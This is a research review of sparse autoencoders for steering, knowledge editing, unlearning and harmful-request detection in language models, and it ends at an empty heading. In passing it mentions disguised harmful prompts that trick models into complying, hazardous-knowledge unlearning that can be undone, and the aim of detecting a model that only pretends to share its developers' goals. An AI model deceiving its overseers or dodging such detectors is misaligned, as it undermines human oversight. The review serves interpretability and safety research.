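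SAEs produced better steering vectors than four of the other methods, including linear probes. A probe's weights only have to separate two sets of examples, and the direction that does this best may not make the model write about the concept.

SAEs failed more clearly at detecting concepts. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.695 for the SAE. The classifier scored well partly because GPT-4o-mini's word choices revealed many of the concepts, which made the test easier than it would be on real text. In a more realistic mix, where only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the SAE's F1 score at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.77 to 0.28, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

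SAEs need no labels, but AxBench suggests that this advantage is small when a language model can write labelled examples cheaply. At AxBench's prices, examples for 16,000 concepts would cost about $130. Wu and colleagues trained difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 directions for about that many concepts, to replace an SAE's latents. However, these methods need a list of concepts first, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from SAE labels.

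### Bad labels or bad latents?

The detection score might have been low because the SAE had no latent for the concept, or because it had one under a different label. To find out, Wu and colleagues ranked all the latents by how well they detected each concept in the training examples and used the best one. This raised the AUROC on new texts from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs therefore usually did contain a latent that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one labelled with that concept. They accept that the labels were part of the problem, since Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

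The same change did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157, so better labels of this kind are not enough. A label based on the text that activates a latent describes what the encoder responds to, but steering uses the decoder direction, which the SAE learns separately. AxBench did not establish whether other latents in the SAEs could have produced the concepts, because neither of its methods for choosing a latent measured the latent's effect on the model's output.

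### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did look at the output. They multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a list of the tokens that the direction would make more likely. They kept the top 20 and computed two scores:

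- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that also appear in this list.
- The output score measures whether turning the latent up really makes the model more likely to produce a token from the list.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the latent up sharply. They then took the best-placed token from the list and computed

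$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent turned up minus $P$ without it. It needs no labelled data and very little computation.

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the early layers and high output scores in the last third of the model. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When the team turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model repeated the word "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At moderate strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and at high strength the model wrote "hair"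 over and over.

The team then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and removed every latent with an output score below 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

Much of the improvement came from differences in how they ran the test, not from the filter. Without the filter, their scores were already 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, and filtering raised them by 86% and 21%. They used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged the ratings for each concept before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each response separately.

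The order of averaging can change a score substantially. Suppose one response covers the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives each response 0. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. The team copied the competing methods' scores from AxBench, so those methods did not get the same benefit.

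The filter also removes concepts, because when a latent fails the test, the method drops its concept from the average instead of finding a better latent for it. The SAE score of 0.546 therefore covers only concepts that its latents can steer, while ReFT-r1's 0.630 at the same layer covers all 500. The experiment does show that a quick test can identify in advance which latents are likely to work. This is useful to someone who can choose freely among an SAE's latents, but less useful to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept.

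Selecting latents statistically has similar limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests several tasks and steering methods and finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it. It also finds that latents whose directions are similarly close to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well. This suggests that a concept may be split among several latents, and that steering with only the top-ranked ones leaves part of it out.

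### Readable SAEs are only slightly better at steering

If a latent's readability is a poor guide to its effect, SAEs with more readable latents should not steer much better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score and steering with AxBench's score, using 100 latents from each SAE.

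They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the more readable SAE in a pair also steers better. Ignoring ties, tau is 1 if this is true of every pair, 0 if it is true of half of them, and −1 if it is never true. Tau was 0.30, which means that the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear relationship at an L0 above 500.

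Wang and colleagues then proposed another way to pick latents by their effect. They measured how spread out the model's next-token predictions were, using the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They turned up one latent at a time and favoured those that changed $C_k$ the most, in either direction. Unlike the output score, this does not depend on which tokens become more likely. The average steering scores were:

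| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in $C_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but these averages imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team divided the latents into groups by their change in $C_k$, tested how well the groups steered, and kept the best group for each SAE. Even so, none of the scores reached half of what AxBench reported for prompts on the Gemma models.

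After this selection, the link between readability and steering disappeared. The 2025 preprint's evidence for this was a correlation of −0.07 between readability and the percentage improvement from selection. This evidence is weak because an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms. In the version published at ICLR, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct comparison, between readability and the steering score after selection, and still report a correlation of about zero. They limit their conclusions to automated interpretability scores and to steering as AxBench measures it. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it does not show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one in the same SAE.

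### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

The most direct challenge to AxBench came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, blamed the machine-written labels and replaced them with tags that people had put on their own posts. The posts came from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

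Their method treats each latent as a simple classifier. It measures the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active, and predicts a tag if that share is above a threshold. It then compares these predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

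$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share fixed at 0.1%. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours latents that are active throughout posts on a topic over those that respond to passing mentions.

They discarded tags that appeared fewer than 50 times and latents with an output score below 0.001. From the rest, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each forum. They steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents at layers 17 and 32. They had developed the method on seven of the forums at layer 32, so the other four forums and all of layer 17 served as a held-out test.

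On several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's LoRA score of around 0.6, but prompts still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal and say SAEs can come close to finetuning when the labels are right.

#### Which concepts, and which LoRA?

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the scores come from different sets of concepts. AxBench drew its concepts at random from a long list of labels, many of them vague. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, with simple tags such as "dinosaur" or "cavalry". Prompt scores also rose on the new concepts, which they attributed to Gemma understanding simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have improved too, but they copied its old score instead of running it on the new concepts.

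AxBench's LoRA score also seems to have been lower than LoRA can achieve. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 from a new run on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B and the benchmark's own judge, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The new score is slightly inflated because it comes from the training setting that steered best, but it is still well above even the score AxBench reported for prompting on that model. The rebuttal used a larger model, so its scores are not directly comparable with these. Still, the new result suggests that a method could match AxBench's LoRA score and fall short of good finetuning.

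#### What the rebuttal does establish

The labels were still a problem. On the concept rating alone, steering with the relabelled latents scored close to prompting, while steering with the Neuronpedia labels scored far below it. So turning up a relabelled latent usually makes the model write about the topic in its new label. Most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from the fluency and relevance ratings, which fall when steering disrupts the model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and do not expect it to replace prompts in products.

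To separate the effect of the labels from that of the latents, the two researchers compared their selected latents with random ones, keeping the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected latents still steered better, so some of the improvement came from choosing better latents and not from renaming them. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so latents that closely matched a human tag tended to steer well even when their effect was not tested. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents by detection did not help. The most likely reason is that AxBench required a latent for every concept on its list, while the researchers could keep only the best matches.

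The researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well when they used the same method with a different family of SAEs, so the good results may depend on Gemma Scope.

#### Did AxBench use the wrong steering strength?

Wu and colleagues write that in AxBench they selected the steering factor for each method "independently for every concept". Jørgensen and Hansen also say, contrary to this description, that AxBench used one strength for all latents, whereas they themselves chose a strength for each. Using a single strength would have seriously handicapped SAEs, because latents differ in the steering strength they need.

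The confusion may come from an appendix that mentions a single constant factor. The team used that factor only in an earlier step, to tune the training settings of methods that need training. They acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate steering performance. Because the SAEs were already trained, any underestimate would have affected the competing methods.

Clamping may be a more important difference. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped their latents, while AxBench's main results come from adding directions. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is odd, since the two operations are the same wherever the latent is inactive. They also noticed that weak clamps had much the same effect as strong ones. The formula in their appendix leaves out the step that sets inactive latents to zero. If their code did the same, an inactive latent could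 have had a large negative value, and even a weak clamp would have changed the activation a lot. This would not affect the main results, but it makes the low clamping score a poor guide to how well clamping works.

#### The judge's mistakes

AxBench's AI judge may also underrate steering. With a latent for "training" turned up, Gemma drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. With a latent for Spain turned up, it wrote the text in a piece of code in Spanish. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Both also scored 0 on another rating, so correcting the concept scores would not have changed their overall scores. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

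### Steering with many latents at once

All of these tests used one latent at a time. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) reported better results from combining up to 100 latents. The model had to ask a question that would deepen the discussion of a given topic. The questions were of seven types, such as those about causes, evidence or alternatives, and steering had to produce the intended type without the prompt mentioning it.

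Morise collected at least 10,000 examples of each type and recorded how often each latent was active on them. To measure how well a latent distinguishes two sets of text, $A$ and $B$, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of cases in each set in which the latent is active, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The value of $j$ is about 0.53 for a latent active in 90% of cases in one set and 10% in the other, and 0 for a latent equally common in both. The method adds latents one at a time, choosing whichever should bring the overall pattern of activity closest to the target. It excludes latents that would disturb the pattern found in general text too much.

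On Gemma-2-9B, this SAE steering method beat a prompt instruction on five of the seven question types. On the same task with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored more than 90% of the maximum for matching the intended type on four types, but only about 60% on the weakest. SAE steering can therefore beat a prompt on a narrow task, although the Gemma figures use the best steering strength for each type. The method also needs thousands of labelled examples, so it gives up the main advantage of SAEs. With that much data, difference-in-means would be an obvious competitor, but the main comparison was with prompting and another SAE-based method.

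## Can sparse autoencoders isolate, edit or erase what a model knows?

If each concept has its own latents, changing those latents should change one fact or skill and leave the rest alone. This is a stricter test than steering, which only has to make a concept appear in the output. When researchers compared SAE latents with single entries of the raw activation on this kind of task, the latents usually did no better, and methods trained on labels did best. A few projects used SAEs to remove something unwanted from a model. Of the two best-known cases with language models, a simple alternative did about as well in one, and in the other a simple alternative wasn't tested.

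### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose that a researcher has found some latents that seem to hold a city's country. The test swaps values between two cities:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of those latents.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and overwrite the same latents with Tokyo's values. The model should now answer "Japan".
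3. Make the same swap on "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The "cause" score is the share of swaps that change the intended fact, and the "isolation" score is the share that leave other facts alone. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

A method that scores 90% on cause and 60% on isolation averages 75%. Leaving the model unchanged scores about 50%, because every other fact stays the same.

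Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-2-7B. It scored 48.6% on entities held out of training and 46.8% on new wordings, no better than leaving the model alone. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1% and 65.6%. DAS makes many swaps during training and adjusts a set of directions until the model gives the desired answers. Unlike an SAE, it therefore needs labels giving the desired answer after each swap.

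The SAE had some handicaps. The team trained it on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity and chose its latents by how well they predicted a fact, not by how they affected the output. Its reconstruction errors also disturbed the model during each swap. SAEs later scored better on SAEBench's adapted version of the test, but a supervised method still beat them.

Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French is also one of the harder edits. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, though continent and language were easier to separate. It may be reasonable for a model to link country and language, since people in a Japanese city would probably speak Japanese. A low score can therefore reflect how the model organises its knowledge as well as a fault in the method.

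### Latents against neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a smaller version of the test with a better way of choosing latents. They tried to change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answer about the continent, and vice versa. They compared four public SAEs with DAS and with "neurons", which here means any single entry of an activation.

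For both latents and neurons, they trained a mask that decides which values to swap:

$$z_i' = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, z_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When that value is near 0, latent $i$ keeps its Paris value, and when it is near 1, the latent takes its Tokyo value. Training adjusts each $m_i$ to produce the right answers, while the researchers gradually lower $T$ so that the mask value for each latent ends up close to 0 or 1. This method selects latents by their effect on the output, which AxBench had not done.

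The overall scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Layer 1, changing country | Layer 1, changing continent | Layer 5, changing country | Layer 5, changing continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo Research's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

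Only OpenAI's SAE performed about as well as neurons. Swapping its latents at layer 1 changed the country 95% of the time but left the continent unchanged in only 51% of cases, compared with 93% for DAS. Some of the other SAEs also lost much of the information before any swap. When GPT-2 ran on reconstructions from Bloom's SAE at layer 1, it kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities.

The measured gap between SAEs and DAS may be somewhat larger than the true one. The test had only 40 cities, and the same cities could appear in both the training and test swaps. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, so DAS could have found directions that worked only for those 40 cities. The comparison between latents and neurons is more informative because both used the same kind of mask.

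The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) repeated this comparison on larger models and more tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), a team of 23 mostly from universities, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Atticus Geiger had helped develop DAS, so he had an interest in its success. But Aaron Mueller, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov had helped produce one of the best-known positive results for SAEs, the gender-bias experiment described below.

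MIB has two tracks. One tests methods for finding a circuit, meaning the parts of a model and the connections between them that matter most for a task. The other tests methods, including SAEs, for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate variable.

Adding 17 and 25, for example, requires carrying a one. To test whether some latents hold the carried digit, researchers replace those latents' values with the ones from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the latents hold only that digit, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. MIB counts how often the model gives the answer expected after the swap.

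For Gemma-2-2B, the average scores across layers, in per cent, were:

| Variable | Whole activation | SAE latents | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct answer to a science question | 63 | 70 | 82 | 88 |
| Position of that answer in the list | 43 | 54 | 63 | 76 |
| A city's continent | 48 | 64 | 66 | 75 |
| A city's country | 49 | 49 | 53 | 57 |
| A city's language | 45 | 53 | 54 | 62 |

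The SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope, did clearly worse than neurons on the science questions but were close on the facts about cities. At each method's best layer, they were a point ahead of neurons on continent and language. On Llama-3.1-8B, neurons again had the higher average on all five variables. No method found the carried digit in Gemma, and even DAS found only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry a one, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions can capture.

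Some evidence supports looking beyond directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear steps.

Training the masks required labelled examples for both SAE latents and neurons, so MIB's scores did not reflect SAEs' ability to find latents without labels. The team limited its criticism to variables that researchers already know they want to find. The result still undermines a basic argument for SAEs. The 2023 papers had shown that people could interpret latents more easily than neurons, but the latents were no better at isolating what the model used.

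### Erasing hazardous knowledge

Developers might want a model to lose a whole area of knowledge, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Removing it is called unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with sparse autoencoders on two small Gemma models, using a standard set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

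They looked for latents that were often active on text about hazardous biology but rarely active on Wikipedia. In a case study, they first set a latent for evolution and natural selection to zero, but the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 99%. Next, they forced the latent to a negative value whenever it was active. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with equal confidence. The latent's highest natural value on the hazardous text was about 11.

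If the latent had held the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough to erase that knowledge. Forcing the latent far below zero pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which is closer to steering than to erasing.

Farrell and colleagues checked whether the direction of the push mattered. They kept the biology latents as detectors but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On the older Gemma model, the random directions worked just as well. The SAE's main role there may have been to detect biology text, which any large push would then disrupt.

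In their main comparison, Farrell and colleagues changed 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an established method that finetunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. The two methods could lower the score on hazardous questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but caused a smaller increase in the model's loss on ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve for the SAE method to match finetuning.

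RMU was a strong baseline, but it did not cleanly erase the knowledge either. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Other researchers had recovered a significant part of the knowledge from RMU models by removing a single direction from their activations. The SAE method also left the knowledge in the weights, so it could protect a model only if users could not switch the intervention off.

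Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) still fixed the values of particular latents, while *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) proposed "dynamic guardrails" that adapt which latents they change. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), in its review of earlier work, describes the guardrails as precise, with little effect on other knowledge. *CRISP* (2025) aims for unlearning that persists, whereas *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026) intervenes while the model is in use. *Neuralyzing the Trace* presented another method the same month. To overturn the 2024 result, a method would have to beat finetuning on both kinds of side effect.

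### Erasing concepts from image generators

SAEs have done better at unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A developer might want such a model to stop drawing in a certain style but still produce other images normally. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on a diffusion model's activations and suppressed the latents associated with the unwanted concept. They reported the best results to date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for this task, and said the method could remove several concepts in turn and resisted prompts designed to bring a concept back.

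SAeUron was compared with other methods built for unlearning, which is a much stronger test than a comparison with neurons. It makes image generation take about 10% longer. It also works less well on concepts missing from the SAE's training data, so a developer may need to know in advance which concepts to include.

Later work has questioned how neatly the latents match concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that SAeUron can spread one concept over several latents, so removing it takes more computation, and trains SAEs with labels to prevent this. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses concept identities during training to keep concepts apart. Both approaches give up the advantage of training without labels.

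### Removing gender bias from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported one of the most cited successes, using a procedure called SHIFT that SAEBench's SCR metric later automated. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. They then tried to remove its reliance on gender without any examples of female professors or male nurses.

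The team first had to find the latents that influenced the classifier. Setting thousands of latents to zero one at a time would have been slow, so they estimated the effect of each from its value $z_i$ and a gradient:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx -z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's error, and the gradient is how fast the error changes as the latent's value rises. A latent with a value of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 has an estimated effect of 0.6, so setting it to zero should raise the error by about 0.6. For greater accuracy, the team used gradients from ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

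This produced 67 latents. The researchers read the text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They could not do the same with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable. They also tried concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text using only measures of how closely it matches each concept in a list.

None of these baselines tested the obvious shortcut of deleting gendered words from the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did so. Its author removed pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs", then trained an ordinary linear probe on the same biased data. The table gives each method's accuracy on balanced data, along with its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses):

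| Method | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Word deletion matched SHIFT only when the probe used layer 1, and did worse at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. But someone who only wants an unbiased classifier can use any layer, and deleting words takes far less work than training SAEs for every part of a model.

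The post also showed that SHIFT itself relied heavily on individual words. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE placed right after the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. Setting only those ten to zero gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Setting only the other 45 to zero gave 84% and 58.5%.

The author thought the dataset was too easy and did not conclude that SHIFT was a bad method. A commenter agreed but worried that SHIFT might work only where deleting words would also work. The commenter also noted that reading the latents can reveal a bias nobody had noticed, an advantage the accuracy figures don't measure. Deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem.

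Shan and Mueller (2026) later studied a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and found that setting selected latents to zero reduced demographic bias without harming the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. This is a better test of isolation because it checks that related knowledge remains intact.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors reported on Tilde Research's blog that SAEs had beaten baselines on a real company's problem. The company, Benchify, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs. Benchify did not want the tests to use regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, but the model kept writing them. The team used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write one and steer it away.

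They trained the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on a billion tokens, mostly Python code. According to Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* page, this took only about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Tilde advises against using them for general purposes because their training data was so specialised.

The baselines were better than those in many early SAE studies. Benchify had already tried rewriting its prompt and having another model rewrite the answers. The researchers also compared the SAE with probes and steering directions trained on examples they had collected. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that this, if true, was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild". He was surprised that steering gave finer control than a prompt, and guessed that larger models would follow the long instructions without help. He saw about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with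 its training examples for the probes.

A commenter on his post suggested a simpler method. Software can easily recognise a regular expression, so Benchify could discard any answer that contains one and ask the model again. If a share $p$ of answers contain one and attempts are independent, this takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, or two when $p = 1/2$. The team replied that it had not considered this baseline and suspected the method would do well. Benchify had not deployed the SAE system, because it was prioritising other parts of its product.

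## What did Google DeepMind test, and what did it stop working on?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built Gemma Scope and spent much of 2024 on SAE research. It then compared SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, and the SAEs performed worse. In March 2025 the team published the result and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, though it did not reject SAEs entirely. Most of its later work is consistent with that decision.

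### Why the team wanted a practical test

Smith and colleagues, eight members of the team, could not check their SAEs against a model's true concepts and were unsure that such concepts exist, so they judged SAEs by their usefulness instead. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that is hard to do without them.

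The team therefore looked for a downstream task on which it could compare SAEs with a well-built baseline. The best result would have been for SAEs to beat the baseline, but the team would also have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to it in a clearly different way. Even if SAEs failed, the task could be used to test future ones.

The task had to have an objective score, matter to people outside interpretability, and give SAEs a plausible advantage. The team chose to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the detector's training data. It expected an SAE probe, which has few weights, to do better than a linear probe on those kinds.

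### Detecting harmful requests

The probes classified whether a user wanted something harmful, based on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label depended on the request, not the model's response, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if its wording tricked the model into complying.

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones by putting them inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in a text. A probe that only detected dangerous words would wrongly flag the word-counting prompts.

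The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. It also used disguises and innocent tasks that did not appear in the training data. Where the disguises varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the OOD test harder.

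The team compared four kinds of probe at layer 20, where results were most reliable:

- a linear probe on the raw activation;
- a probe on a single SAE latent;
- a probe on between 2 and 50 latents;
- a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

The probe on reconstructions has little practical use, but it shows whether the SAE has kept the information that the task needs.

Taking the highest value across the prompt (max-pooling) generally worked best. Using only the value at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request there. That could explain why max-pooling helped less than it had in Anthropic's bioweapons study.

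The team also worried that its SAEs were unsuited to the task. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without real replies from the model. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and separately finetuned the old ones on it. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used finetuning, which was easier. Further variations, such as resetting some latents or adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data, made no clear difference.

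### The linear probe was almost perfect

| Probe | On data like the training data | On OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, raw activation | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases after finetuning |
| Several latents | Nearly perfect with enough latents | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
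| Linear probe, reconstruction | About 0.002 below the raw activation | 0.048 below with Gemma Scope, 0.039 below after finetuning |

An SAE probe needed 5 to 20 latents to fit the training data well. It did well on new examples of the same kind but worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

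If the figures are differences in AUROC, like the team's other scores, a probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions would rank about one OOD pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations.

The experiment could not have shown that SAE probes were noticeably better than the baseline, because the baseline, a linear probe, scored 0.999. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did. SAE probes could still have matched the linear probe, but they scored lower.

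### A flaw that the SAEs exposed

The SAEs also helped the team find flaws in its data, which the comparison doesn't measure. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by spotting questions. Some formatting, such as brackets at the end of prompts, also gave away which set a prompt came from.

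The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and generalised less well, so SAEs contributed to its near-perfect score.

The team doubted that it would have noticed the question marks with only the usual use of linear probes. But it acknowledged that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by reading the text that most strongly activates a linear probe, and thought this would probably have worked here too. Because such flaws are in the data rather than in the model, researchers could use SAEs for a small model such as Gemma 2 to check data before training a probe on a larger model.

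### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues divided what a probe can learn into noise, shortcuts and real signal. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples. A shortcut, such as the question marks, also works on new examples of the same kind but fails when the kind of data changes. Both types of probe did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, so noise could not explain the gap. The SAE probes must have relied more on shortcuts or captured less of the real signal.

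The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each has its own latent or small group of latents. It offered four explanations of what might have gone wrong:

| Possible explanation | What it would imply about SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | The problem may be fundamental, since even a perfect SAE would not isolate a concept that people need |
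| The SAE represents the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training might solve the problem |
| The SAE has no latents for some of the relevant concepts | Better training might solve the problem |
| The SAE represents shortcuts just as well as real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal | SAE probes might work if someone removed the misleading latents |

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. It noted that it had already done much of what the last one would require, because cleaning the data removed shortcuts for both kinds of probe. It also considered whether harmful intent might be too vague to have a clear representation, since the labels depend on the labeller's values, though it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

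A linear probe on the full reconstruction can use every latent at once, so it can succeed even if harmful intent depends on hundreds of concepts. It still did noticeably worse on the OOD data, so limiting the probe to a few latents cannot be the whole problem. The SAEs must have lost or distorted useful information. This supports the two explanations that better training might address, although finetuning on chat data recovered only about a fifth of this drop in performance.

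### What the team decided

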